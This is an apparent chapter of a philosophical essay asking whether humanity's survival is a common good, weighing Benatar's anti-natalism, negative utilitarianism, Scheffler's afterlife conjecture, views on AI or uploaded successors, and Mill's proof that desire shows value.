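People who speak of the end of the world do not always mean human extinction. In an interview for DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet said that some people mean extinction, while others mean that civilisation will collapse or be transformed, sometimes into a utopia. An Evangelical who longs for Christ's return expects the saved to live for ever, so she can welcome the end of the world and still be horrified by the thought of humanity dying out as a species. The creator of the philosophers' survey on Daily Nous argued that nearly all world religions rule out biological extinction, because they hold that people have immortal souls and a place in a plan that cannot be completed without them.

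*Belief in the immortal soul makes believers more accepting of end-of-the-world scenarios* (Levesque, 2016) describes five small studies in which people who believed in an immortal soul were readier to accept an article that said the world would soon end. People can accept such a prediction without hoping it comes true.

It is also hard to infer from people's apocalyptic beliefs what they will do. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, people who thought God or other supernatural forces would cause the end of the world were less likely to support measures against global dangers. But Petrova reports that people who thought the end would be good were more willing than others to support extreme measures, which puzzled the researchers.

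### Arguments for letting humanity end

The surveys record that a few people think extinction would be good, but not their reasons. Several philosophers and campaigners have argued for extinction, though few of them want anyone killed. People who would welcome replacement by machines differ from this group, since many of them think humanity would live on in its successors.

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence always harms a person. He compares a world where a person exists with one where she never does.

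| | She exists | She never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

In the first row, never existing is better, because the absence of pain is good and its presence is bad. In the second, Benatar argues that existing is no better, because a person who never exists is not deprived of the pleasure she would have had. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage. If he is right, it would have been better not to start even a blissful life with a single toothache.

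Benatar thinks this asymmetry explains several common beliefs. Most people think that a couple should not have a child who would be in constant agony, but that they have no duty to have a child just because she would be happy. People are sad that strangers in a distant country suffer, but not that an uninhabited island has no happy islanders. He concludes that it would be better if people had no more children and humanity died out. He does not recommend killing anyone, because a life that was not worth starting can still be worth continuing. He also recognises that the last generation would have a hard time, and considers whether this could justify having some children to make the decline gradual.

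The main reply to Benatar is that he judges absent pain and absent pleasure by different rules when someone never exists. He says the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. By the same rule, the absence of pain should be good only if someone is spared it, and nobody is spared anything if nobody exists. If he drops the rule, absent pain can be good, but absent pleasure can then be bad. Either way, never existing is no longer automatically better than existing. Benatar answers that the absence of pain is good when judged by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. His critics say the absence of pleasure is bad when judged by those same interests.

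The beliefs he appeals to also have another explanation. A child born into agony would exist to complain about her parents' decision, but a happy child they decided not to have would not. This explains why parents have a duty not to have the first child but no duty to have the second, without implying that ordinary lives harm the people who live them.

Benatar has a second argument that does not depend on the asymmetry. He thinks people's lives are much worse than they believe, because they forget pain, get used to hardship and compare themselves with others who are no better off. Psychologists have found evidence of all three tendencies. But it is hard to show that someone who has thought carefully about her life and is glad to have it must be mistaken.

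Negative utilitarians reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They hold that reducing suffering matters much more than increasing happiness or, in the strongest version, that it is all that matters. On that version, no world could be better than one with nobody in it. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that, on this view, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would have a duty to use it. He considered this a refutation, and many philosophers have agreed.

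Negative utilitarians usually reply that nobody has such a weapon, and that a real attempt would probably leave survivors in misery. Animals would also go on suffering, with nobody left to help them. These are good reasons not to try to destroy the world, but they don't explain why using Smart's weapon would be wrong. Some add that ordinary utilitarians have the same problem, since they would have to kill everyone if happier beings could take humanity's place. A more moderate negative utilitarian can avoid Smart's conclusion by giving happiness some weight, but then the case for extinction depends on how much suffering the future is likely to contain.

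Others want humanity to die out for the sake of nature. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) lists the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, among groups that have openly called for extinction. Its American founder, Les Knight, wants people to stop having children so that other species can recover, and its motto is "May we live long and die out". A supporter can consistently campaign against nuclear weapons, give blood and want people who are already alive to live long lives.

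An obvious reply is that nature would recover without human extinction if there were fewer people and they did less damage. A few million people could leave most of the world's forests alone. Knight has answered that as long as one couple can have children, the whole problem could return. It could, but that would take many centuries, and people might have learned to do less damage by then. How much other species would gain from human extinction also depends on what is valuable about them. It would probably help the variety of species and the wildness of places, but the gain in the welfare of individual animals is much less certain, because many wild animals die young from hunger, disease or predators.

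The philosopher Todd May, in *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, imagines a couple who know that their child will grow up to be another Hitler. They would love the child anyway, but they ought not to have it. He then asks whether it might likewise be wrong for anyone to have children, if humanity's children will together do more harm than good. In the United States alone, people slaughter about 130 million pigs, 32 million cows and eight billion chickens a year, and many of these animals live in terrible conditions. May believes that human extinction would radically reduce the suffering of other animals.

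On the other side, May lists what people add to the world. They make art, do science and look forward to things, and they can consider what kind of life they want and try to live it. Weighing these against the suffering of pigs requires comparing very different goods and evils, which pluralists think is not always possible. May does not conclude that humanity should end, and he gives the main reply to his own argument. People could stop doing most of this harm by closing factory farms, cutting down fewer forests and reducing poverty so that everyone could afford humanely raised food. This reply will be less convincing if people know this for another two hundred years and still do nothing.

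In *Would extinction be so bad?* (2021), Roger Crisp considers it an open question whether the planet's continued existence is valuable, given the amount of suffering on it. Suppose an asteroid is about to destroy all life on Earth in an instant, and a single astronaut can deflect it. Deflecting it would make possible all future happiness, but also every future famine and every case of torture. If some agonies are so terrible that no amount of happiness for other people could make up for them, she might have a reason to let the asteroid hit.

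One reply is that uncertainty about whether humanity should continue is a reason to keep the choice open. If the astronaut deflects the asteroid, people can keep thinking about the question, and can stop having children if they decide that humanity should end. If she does nothing and that is a mistake, nobody can correct it. But someone will be tortured in the meantime, and nobody can undo that either. A better reply may be that the asteroid would kill billions of people who want to live, and letting it do so would wrong them, however good or bad the future would be. The asteroid case is therefore an imperfect test of whether it is good for humanity to continue, for the same reason that the surveys about deadly catastrophes are.

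### Whether a common good requires everyone to agree

A defender of the survival argument still has to justify disregarding these dissenters. They could look for some kind of unanimity after all, accept a large majority as enough, or require only that nobody could reasonably object.

A unanimous preference for humanity's survival is unattainable. If one person in ten thousand wanted humanity to end, that would be 800,000 people. Requiring unanimity would also give a veto to anyone who objected out of spite. Nobody requires it for the common good of a town. Clean drinking water is part of that good even if one resident hates his neighbours and hopes the reservoir runs dry, because he has to drink too.

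Whether survival is a common good seems to depend on people's interests rather than their opinions. Most people who object to humanity's survival do not say it is bad for them personally. Benatar objects on behalf of people who would otherwise be born, and Knight on behalf of other species. Both could benefit from living in a society whose members expect it to last, even while believing that humanity should end. If so, survival could still be in everyone's interest.

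But a defender who uses this reply has to apply it to both sides. Neither Benatar nor the childless woman of ninety is speaking of their own interests, so if his preference doesn't show that extinction would be good for him, hers doesn't show that survival would be good for her. A theory of welfare that counts every preference would count both of theirs, and survival would then be bad for Benatar in at least one respect.

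A large majority is much easier to find than unanimity. Majority voting is a sensible way to make decisions, because a town has to do something about its bridge even if people disagree, but it is less suited to showing that a good is common. If nine households in ten can't make their wall a common good by voting to have the tenth pay for it, ninety-nine in a hundred can't either. When everyone prefers a plan, nobody objects to what it does to them, but a plan that 99 per cent prefer may still ruin the other 1 per cent.

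For this reason, near-unanimity differs from unanimity in more than degree. Whether the difference matters here depends on what survival requires of the minority. At present it requires very little, since people who think humanity should die out are free to have no children. That could change if birth rates fell so far that governments began forcing women to have babies. Almost everyone might still want humanity to survive, but ensuring its survival would then harm those women.

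People who say extinction would be neither good nor bad can be included if a common good requires only that no one opposes it, since those who are truly indifferent don't oppose survival. If a common good requires an interest that everyone shares, their indifference is some evidence that they lack that interest. It isn't proof, because people can be indifferent to something they will later need, as a teenager may be to his pension.

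The last possibility is to ask whether anyone could reasonably object, much as T. M. Scanlon does in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks an act is wrong if every set of principles that permitted it could be reasonably rejected by someone affected. Objections must be based on what a principle would do to individual people, so small benefits to millions of strangers cannot be added up to outweigh one person's serious complaint. Objections made purely for the sake of nature or of reducing total suffering do not count.

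This would deal with Knight and the negative utilitarians, but it would also remove some of the reasons for wanting humanity to survive. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied Scanlon's theory to extinction in 2017 and concluded that extinction would be wrong only because of its effects on existing people, such as early death or despair. Nobody could complain of never having been born. If people painlessly and willingly let humanity die out, there might be no grounds for objection under the theory.

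The test also does not fully answer Benatar. If humanity continues, some people will be born into lives of unbearable pain, and they will exist to complain about it. A defender could reply that this is an objection to letting such lives happen, not to humanity's survival. But that reply is incomplete as long as nobody knows how humanity can survive without such lives.

An objection to survival is not unreasonable just because few people share it, since even a near-universal preference might be mistaken. Benatar's argument may be wrong, but philosophers have had to work to say where. Under a test of reasonable objection, one good argument against survival would count for more than a billion careless ones, and the same is true of arguments for survival. A defender who adopts this test doesn't need to be right about the size of the majority in step 2, but does have to show what is wrong with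 Benatar's table.

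## What people want when they want humanity to survive

Step 3 of the survival argument is that people who want humanity to survive want the same thing, though not necessarily for the same reason. Two brothers who want to keep the family farm want the same thing even if one loves the quiet and the other wants the income. But if one wants the land to stay in the family and the other wants it to stay a farm, they only seem to agree, and they would disagree about selling it to a good farmer from outside the family.

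*Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) distinguishes going extinct from being extinct. Going extinct is the process by which humanity ends, which might involve billions of deaths or only a century without births. Being extinct is the condition afterwards, when there are no people. Someone can dread one without dreading the other, just as some people fear dying but not being dead.

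Four cases help to separate the things people might want.

1. Killing: a virus kills everyone within a week.
2. Infertility: everyone painlessly becomes infertile, and the people now alive live out their lives.
3. Replacement: people have fewer and fewer children and create successors of another kind, perhaps conscious machines, which flourish after the last human has died of old age.
4. Remnant: families choose to be small until only ten thousand people are left, and their descendants live decent lives in one valley for a million years.

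Almost everyone who wants humanity to survive would object to the virus. Philosophers who have tried to explain why extinction would be bad disagree about the other three cases.

### The people who would die

The simplest explanation is that extinction would harm people who are now alive. On this account, the virus would be the worst possible disaster because it would kill the most people, but humanity's absence afterwards would not make it worse. Infertility would be bad only because it would harm living people, such as couples who long for a child and old people with nobody to nurse them.

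Scanlon's contractualism leads to a similar view. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) argues that contractualists cannot object to extinction on the ground that it would prevent millions of births or end rational life and civilisation. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) write that Scanlon does not allow people to reject a moral principle by appealing to impersonal values, so the loss of civilisation matters only in how it affects someone.

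Beard and Kaczmarek object that Finneron-Burns assumes people cannot be harmed by never existing. If they could be, people who are never born would have a complaint. But then the third child that a couple chose not to have would also seem to have a complaint against them, which few people believe.

Kaczmarek and Beard also appeal to the dead. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, they argue that extinction would be wrong even if everyone alive chose it, because it would make the sacrifices of people who suffered for posterity less worthwhile. On this view, a unanimous decision to have no more children might still wrong the dead. However, most people who made such sacrifices had nearer beneficiaries in mind. A soldier who died in 1944 to free France did help to free it, and this will remain true even if nobody lives there in the year 3000.

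Harm to the living also doesn't seem to be what makes extinction distinctive. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference seems to be that other people will outlive them, and an account based only on deaths cannot explain why that matters.

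### The people who would never live

Derek Parfit and Toby Ord both thought the greatest loss from extinction would be the loss of humanity's future. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people would still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and hundred-year lifespans. That is about 60,000 future people for each person now alive. If most of them would have good lives, and a good life makes the world better, the welfare lost through extinction would far exceed the harm done by the deaths.

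On this account, infertility is almost as bad as the virus. So is the remnant, because a population of ten thousand that lasted a million years would live ten billion years in total, which the present population lives in about fifteen months. Replacement might be no loss at all. In 2017 Derek Shiller went further and argued that if artificial minds would have much better lives than human beings, people should cause their own extinction to free resources for those minds.

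Many philosophers reject the assumption that adding happy people improves the world. They think parents should make their children's lives go well, but that the world is no worse if a couple has no children. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, notes that if only welfare matters, it also makes no difference how lives are spread over time. One enormous generation would then be better than a trillion smaller ones if it contained more welfare in total.

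In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues compared a future with one million people at a time for 300,000 years and a future with one billion at a time for 300 years. Both futures had the same total number of people, the same happiness and the same 300 billion years of human life. Participants preferred the longer future. The researchers conclude that people want humanity to last a long time, in addition to wanting future people to be happy. They planned a further study to test whether this is because people find their own lives more meaningful if they know humanity will last.

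Participants may have had other reasons for their choice. Three hundred years is short enough that they could picture humanity ending in the lifetime of their great-great-great-grandchildren. It is also hard not to imagine a planet with a thousand times fewer people as more pleasant, whatever the instructions said about happiness. But if the result holds up, it is evidence that the preference for survival is not simply a preference for more welfare.

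In *A good exit*, Handfield considers a similar choice. He compares a population the size of New York that dies out fairly soon with one the size of Swindon, a town in England, that lasts far longer. Each life in one population has a counterpart in the other that is neither better nor worse. Handfield sees no reason to prefer either history, and concludes that a long existence has no value in itself for a species. He may be right even if most people prefer the longer history, in which case they would share a preference for something no better than the alternative.

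### What would matter if nobody came after

In his Berkeley lectures, *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) used "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after one's own death. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* sets out his two main thought experiments. In the doomsday scenario, you will live a normal life, but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after you die. In the infertility scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody can have children any more, so humanity is about to disappear although no one dies early.

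Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that, without an afterlife of this kind, many things people now care about would matter less to them. In a passage that Cholbi (2015) quotes, Scheffler predicts that people would see less reason to pursue these things and would be "less convinced of their value or worth". The most obvious examples are activities whose results come later, such as research on a cancer treatment that needs another fifty years. A scientist doing that work would know that hardly anyone would be left to treat. Scheffler thought the loss might extend to art, philosophy and even the pleasures of food and sex.

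People know they will die, and most of them still find meaning in their lives. Teaching notes from Pomona College contrast this with the despair Scheffler expected people to feel if they learned that humanity would end soon after them. If he is right, people depend in an important way on strangers who do not exist yet.

This would help the survival argument by connecting humanity's future to the lives of people now alive. The childless woman of ninety might have an interest in other people outlasting her after all, if she has spent her life restoring a library. But the conjecture is a prediction about how people would react, and some philosophers doubt it. In their comments on the lectures, Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt thought that people could go on caring about more than Scheffler allowed. Frankfurt included whatever people value for its own sake, so a woman who plays the piano alone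 may play just as happily in a world without children.

Another objection is that humanity cannot last for ever. In *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of the published lectures in Boston Review, Mark Johnston worried that life would then resemble a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with the money of later ones. If the value of every generation's activities depended on the value of the next generation's, the last generation's activities would have no value, and so neither would those of any earlier generation. Handfield avoids this conclusion by assuming that people need others to continue their projects for a substantial time but not for ever. This is a sensible reply, but it means that people alive today may need humanity to last only a few more centuries.

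On Scheffler's account, more than a biological species has to continue. Knutzen describes people as attached to a way of life with a particular culture and history, and emphasises that Scheffler sees something conservative in valuing, since people want what they value to last. The ten thousand people in the valley might keep enough of that way of life if they still read books and sang old songs. If they had forgotten everything, their survival would comfort the librarian much less.

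### Humanity for its own sake

Johann Frick argued in 2017 that humanity has final value, like a great work of art or a natural wonder. Someone who responds properly to that value will want humanity to last, but need not want more people alive at any one time. Frick can therefore explain why trillions of people living at once would be no substitute for a long human history.

Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, finds this unclear. Someone can cherish the Great Sphinx of Giza without wanting more sphinxes, but unlike the Sphinx, people die. If each human being has final value, people could respect that value without having children, and humanity would end. If humanity as a whole has final value, it is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old. But then Frick needs to explain how many people it takes to make up humanity. He could probably accept the comparison with a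 forest, though it leaves him without a clear verdict on the remnant.

The number of people may matter less than what they can do. Frick imagines generations that know nothing of those before them. He thinks the species would survive but much of what people mean by "humanity" would be lost. Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would live on without complex language, art or science, and she suspects many people would think humanity had ended.

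Knutzen builds a different idea on a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought it would be a shame if humanity ended with some of its long endeavours incomplete. Knutzen distinguishes the value of continuing something from the value of progress towards a goal. Art arguably has no reachable goal, but science aims at a systematic understanding of nature. Science resembles a relay race that lasts for many lifetimes, in which runners share in the team's victory even if they died long before the finish. On this view, extinction would be bad partly because it would stop science before it reached its goal.

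Knutzen thinks hunger and injustice are reasons to make sure that any people who exist have enough to eat and live under fair institutions, but not reasons for humanity to continue. Finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to continue, even though it is less urgent.

One difficulty is that extinction would no longer be bad in this way once people had finished their business. Knutzen accepts this, because unfinished business is meant to be only part of the explanation. A bigger problem for the survival argument is that people may not share the business. A shepherd who has never wondered about the laws of physics has no obvious interest in anyone finishing the search for them. Knutzen replies that a project can be worth finishing even if not everyone shares it. That may be true, but a common good has to serve interests that everyone shares.

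In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues against counting humanity itself as valuable, in addition to the welfare of future people. Even those who believe in this extra value would not want humanity to continue if every future life would be miserable, so the value must have a limit. To illustrate the problem, suppose a future contains a thousand lives. Half are barely worth living and count for 1 each, and half are barely not worth living and count for −1 each. The total is zero, so any extra value makes this future better than extinction.

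Now suppose that one of the good lives is slightly bad instead, which brings the total to −2. If extinction is now at least as good as survival, humanity's extra value is no greater than the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad one. If survival is still better, the same question arises after each further change. At some point survival must stop being better, but Fanciullo sees no principled way to decide where. He argues that it doesn't help to say the futures in between are on a par with extinction, because someone would still have to say where parity ends.

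Fanciullo admits that this proves only that nobody can say how much extra value humanity has, not that it has none. This will probably not trouble value pluralists. A woman may value both her privacy and her safety without being able to say how much of one she would trade for the other, and it would be odd to conclude that she values only her safety.

The table shows how someone who relied on just one of these accounts would probably compare the four cases with an ordinary good human future.

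| Account | Killing | Infertility | Replacement | Remnant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people now alive | Very bad | Bad if people suffer | Bad if people suffer | Bad if people suffer |
| Lost future welfare | Very bad | Very bad | Possibly better | Very bad |
| Loss of an afterlife | Bad | Very bad | Depends on what successors continue | Depends on what the remnant continues |
| Humanity's final value | Very bad | Very bad | Depends on whether successors are humanity | Perhaps not bad |
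| Unfinished business | Bad | Bad | Not bad if successors finish it | Bad if too few people are left to finish it |

The virus is the only case that is bad on every account. But most people would object almost as strongly to a virus that spared one village, so their agreement that the killing is bad shows little about whether they want humanity itself to continue. Most people probably accept more than one of these accounts, and may not know which matters most to them until they have to choose between the cases.

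### Different generations want different futures

People who give the same reason for wanting humanity to survive may still want different things, if each wants it for the sake of her own generation. Handfield thinks the most powerful reasons to prolong the species are partial in this way. They depend on people's own attachments and projects, and people in other generations do not share them.

Humanity will end eventually, so some generation has to be the last. Delaying extinction spares one generation that misfortune, but another will suffer it instead. Handfield represents this with a simple formula:

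wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n)

Here w is the welfare of generation i, and n is the number of generations there will ever be. Private goods, p, are those a generation produces and enjoys itself. Shared goods, s, are those it gains when later generations carry on its projects. Suppose each generation has private goods worth 10, and shared goods worth 3 if one generation follows it and 4 if two do.

| Humanity ends after | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
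|---|---|---|---|
| One generation | 10 | – | – |
| Two generations | 13 | 10 | – |
| Three generations | 14 | 13 | 10 |

Each generation gains 3 if another follows it. The first generation gains only 1 more if there is also a third, so it has a much weaker reason than the second to want a third.

Partial reasons can also conflict with what is impartially best. If the third generation's private goods were −8, because its members would live in terrible conditions, the second generation would still gain 3 by bringing them into existence. Handfield thinks if humanity lasts long enough, a generation will eventually face this choice, and may find it hard to admit that it would be better to stop.

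He does not think the partial reasons cancel out. Prolonging humanity benefits the generation that would have been last, and the new last generation would otherwise not have existed at all. He also grants that any benevolent observer would want people's projects to succeed. But people can want something to succeed without having an interest in it. A stranger on a train may sincerely hope that a student passes her exam, even though the result makes no difference to his own life.

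The survival argument faces a serious problem if "humanity" means all generations. A potter in ancient Athens may have needed people to use and admire his pots for a few centuries, but it is doubtful that his life went better because humanity survived the twentieth century. Each generation may want humanity to survive, but it mainly wants people to live for some time after its own members have died.

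The problem is smaller if "humanity" means everyone now alive, because they belong to roughly the same generations and would all suffer from an early end. A teacher in Nairobi and a gardener in Kyoto both need younger people to take over their work, so they share an interest in humanity surviving for at least the next few centuries. But each also needs those younger people to care about particular things, such as reading Swahili poetry for the teacher and pruning pine trees for the gardener.

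Handfield thinks this cultural connection matters more than biology. If aliens in a distant part of the universe happened to produce the works people had hoped their descendants would create, this would do nothing for those people. But later beings of another species could carry on human projects, provided their culture grew out of ours.

### When "humanity" includes its successors

In June 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel, a billionaire technology investor, whether he would prefer the human race to endure. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes the exchange. Thiel hesitated for some time, said that the question contained many others, and then answered yes. He added that he wanted people to have the power to transform their hearts, minds and entire bodies.

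Torres takes this to mean that Thiel wants a new species to take over. If so, Thiel said "yes" to a different question from the one most people would have heard. Thiel may see it differently. A person can change a great deal and still be the same person, and Thiel did not say that anyone should die to make room for something else.

People who want successors want different kinds. Thiel said he would rather keep his body than become a computer program that simulated him. Others hope to upload their minds by copying the structure of their brains into computers. Still others want AI systems that were never human to inherit the world. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, has said he often meets people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity because the future would be better with AI alone. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in San Francisco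 called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind".

Uploading is especially hard to classify. Torres argues that an uploaded mind would not be the person it came from, because a program, unlike a person, can be copied. If two copies of someone were both that person, destroying one would leave the same person both alive and dead. Some philosophers think a person could survive as an upload, at least if there was only one. But if Torres is right and everyone uploaded, everyone would have died and copies would have taken their place. People who expected to live on as uploads might welcome this as survival, while others would regard it as mass suicide.

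Whether humanity has survived in these cases depends partly on the definition of humanity. Finneron-Burns reports that Nick Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and that Ord would include any new kinds of moral agents that humans bring into existence. On such definitions, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without humanity becoming extinct. Her own definition requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing, so humanity would not have survived in a world of brilliant, contented machines.

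She recognises that she has to explain why human bodies matter, since machines might reason, make music and flourish at least as well as people do. She answers with a distinction from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the universe which species does these things, but it can matter to human beings that their own kind does them. Similarly, a mother at a school concert may want her son to have the solo even though another boy sings better.

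This is a reasonable defence of wanting human successors, but it depends on partiality towards one's own kind. Someone who feels closer to all thinking beings than to her own species would not share it, and people who do share it may still disagree about who counts as their own kind. Few would mind if humans slowly evolved into a slightly different species over a million years, but many would mind if machines designed by a company took over in fifty. Between these cases are people with edited genes, people with computers in their brains and uploads who remember their childhoods, and there is no reason to expect everyone to draw the line in the same place.

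A defender of the survival argument could replace step 3 with a weaker claim, that almost everyone who wants humanity to survive would reject a future with neither human beings nor successors of any kind. This is probably true, and it would be enough to support stopping an asteroid that threatened all life on Earth. But it would not show that people want the same thing when deciding whether to create successors. One person might want governments to ban a project to replace human beings with conscious machines, while another might want governments to fund it, and both could sincerely say they want humanity to survive.

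## Whether a shared preference makes something good

Step 4 of the survival argument is that what almost all members of a group prefer is good for the group. John Stuart Mill made a similar inference in *Utilitarianism* (1861), in a passage that philosophers usually call his "proof". They have criticised and defended it ever since, and many of their arguments also apply to step 4.

### Mill's proof

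*Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility* (Sayre-McCord 2001) reprints Mill's one-paragraph argument that the general happiness is good. Mill wrote that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and that the only evidence that something is desirable is likewise that people desire it. He reasoned that since each person desires his own happiness, each person's happiness is "a good to that person", and the general happiness is a good to all people taken together.

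John Stuart Mill's proof of utilitarianism moves from what people desire to what is desirable, and then from what is good for each person to what is good for all. In 1903 G. E. Moore objected to the first step. "Visible" means able to be seen, so anything people see must be visible. But "desirable" means worth desiring, and people desire plenty of things that are not worth desiring, such as another cigarette.

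Henry Sidgwick objected that if each person desires only his own happiness, perhaps nobody desires the general happiness. Critics often say that reasoning from each person to everyone commits the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is true of each member of a group is true of the whole group. For example, any one driver might reach the beach sooner by taking an empty back road, but if all the drivers took it, none would get there sooner.

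Sayre-McCord thinks Mill made neither mistake. On his reading, Mill treated desire as evidence of what is good, not as its definition. Part of wanting something is that it seems good to you, much as part of looking at a ripe tomato is that it seems red. *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good* defends a version of this old idea. How things seem is evidence of how they are, but other evidence can outweigh it, as when the lighting in a shop makes a blue coat look black.

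The same reading helps with Mill's step from each person's happiness to everyone's. When a woman desires her own happiness, the happiness itself seems good to her, not the fact that it is hers, so she has no basis for denying that other people's happiness is good too. Mill explained in a letter of 1868 that he meant that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then all of them together must be a good. He did not mean that each person's happiness is good for everybody else.

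Sayre-McCord doesn't fully endorse the argument, because he doubts Mill's claims about human psychology. Some people may want happiness only if it is their own. *The Schadenfreude Objection to Geoffrey Sayre-McCord’s Defense of Mill’s Principle of Utility* (Rogers, 2013) raises a further problem about pleasure in other people's misfortunes. If a baker longs for his rival's oven to explode, the explosion presumably seems good to him, but it would be odd to count this as even weak evidence that the explosion would be good. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill’s Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) concludes that Mill can answer the charge that he made clumsy mistakes, but leaves open whether his argument succeeds.

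The survival argument makes the same two moves. It infers from people's preference for survival that survival is good for them, and from this that it is good for humanity. The second move is easier here than in Mill's argument, because his people each want a different thing, whereas almost everyone wants humanity to survive, if step 3 is right. If humanity's survival were good for every human being, little more would be needed to show that it was good for humanity as a group. But if people wanted only to stay alive themselves, Sidgwick's objection would fully apply, since eight billion such wishes do not add up to a wish that anyone should live in the year 3000.

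The move from "preferred" to "good" is harder to defend, and it depends on what the agreement is supposed to establish. Suppose nearly all the members of a rowing club want to keep their old boathouse. Keeping it might be good for them simply because they want it. Their agreement might also be evidence that the boathouse suits the club, since they use it every week. Or it might entitle the committee to spend the club's money on repairs, even if a new boathouse would be better. Any of these could be true without the others.

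### Whether wanting survival makes it good

The claim that survival is good because people want it fits preference-satisfaction theories of welfare, also called desire theories. The simplest version counts people's actual desires. Because false beliefs can lead people to want what is bad for them, many desire theorists count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if she knew the relevant facts.

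It is hard to know what people would want for humanity if they were fully informed, because that depends on how the future will go. Schubert and colleagues found that the promise of a utopia made Oxford students more likely to rank survival first and extinction last. A reliable forecast of permanent tyranny might have had the opposite effect. If only informed desires count, survival is good for people only if they would still want it after seeing what it would bring, which a survey of their present preferences cannot show.

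Fulfilling even an informed desire may not benefit the person who has it. In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease. He hopes that the stranger will recover, and they never meet again. Years later the stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears about it. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. Parfit also described a narrower theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. The appendix has "taken on a life of its own", according to Heathwood in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*.

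On the narrower theory, the childless woman of ninety gains nothing if humanity outlasts her by ten thousand years, unless her wish for it to survive is connected to her own life, as it could be if she had spent her life restoring a library.

Suppose a woman spends forty years building a library for later readers, and a fire destroys it the day before she dies. Even if nobody tells her, her life seems to have gone worse, because her work came to nothing. Some philosophers think that nothing can benefit or harm a person after death, but it would be strange if the same fire two days later made no difference to how well her life went. If the later fire would also make her life go worse, extinction could be bad for people who are already dead, provided it ruined something they had made a part of their lives.

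Desire theories also face a question that Socrates asks in Plato's *Euthyphro*, whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Similarly, people might want humanity to survive because that would be good, or its survival might be good because they want it. The Americans whom Coleman and colleagues surveyed cited human progress and a duty to future generations to explain their answers. They evidently thought that they wanted humanity to survive because that would be good, rather than the other way around.

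If humanity's survival were good because people want it, a drug that removed this desire from everyone might seem to solve the problem of extinction as well as preventing extinction would. A desire theorist can reply that people now want humanity to survive even if they later stop wanting it to. Similarly, a man may want to stay faithful to his wife even if he falls out of love with her, and a drug that made him stop caring about fidelity would not give him what he now wants. But the theorist then has to explain why the desires people had before taking the drug should count for more than the ones they would have afterward.

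Parfit rejected the idea that value comes from desire. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he held that if there were only desires and beliefs about what matters, nothing could truly matter, however much people cared about it. His view is extreme, and a desire theorist can accept that things matter only to the people who care about them. But even on a desire theory, the shared preference makes survival good mainly for people whose own lives involve projects that depend on the future, and perhaps only for as long as those projects need it.

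### Whether agreement is evidence

Many philosophers treat the badness of extinction as something any acceptable theory must explain. R. N. Smart rejected negative utilitarianism for this reason, and Mogensen raises a related objection to the view that no amount of happiness can make up for the very worst suffering. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* replies that this objection assumes that extinction is bad, and that someone could reasonably disagree, especially if extinction resulted from people choosing not to have children. The strength of such objections depends on whether the widespread judgement against extinction is good evidence that extinction is bad.

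In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed how agreement can be evidence. Suppose each of three people has a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is then 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65 per cent. With 101 such people it rises to about 98 per cent. But if each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of the 101 will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. And if they all copied their answers from the same newspaper, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the newspaper's opinion alone.

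It is unclear whether people can judge well whether humanity's survival is good. As *Desire as a Way of Knowing What Is Good* explains, Mill thought that only people who had experienced both of two pleasures could say which was better. If they disagreed, he accepted the majority's verdict. Nobody has experienced both a world with humanity and a world without it. People can still judge whether human life is worth continuing, but their answer depends partly on how bad the worst suffering is, and few people have experienced it.

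People who have experienced severe pain may not remember it well enough to judge it. In *Pessimism about the Future*, Crisp quotes the English writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered terrible pain from a tumour and wrote that she could later remember only that the pains had occurred, not what they felt like. People under torture might be too desperate to make a balanced judgement, but Crisp points out that, in an important sense, they know better than anyone else what torture is like.

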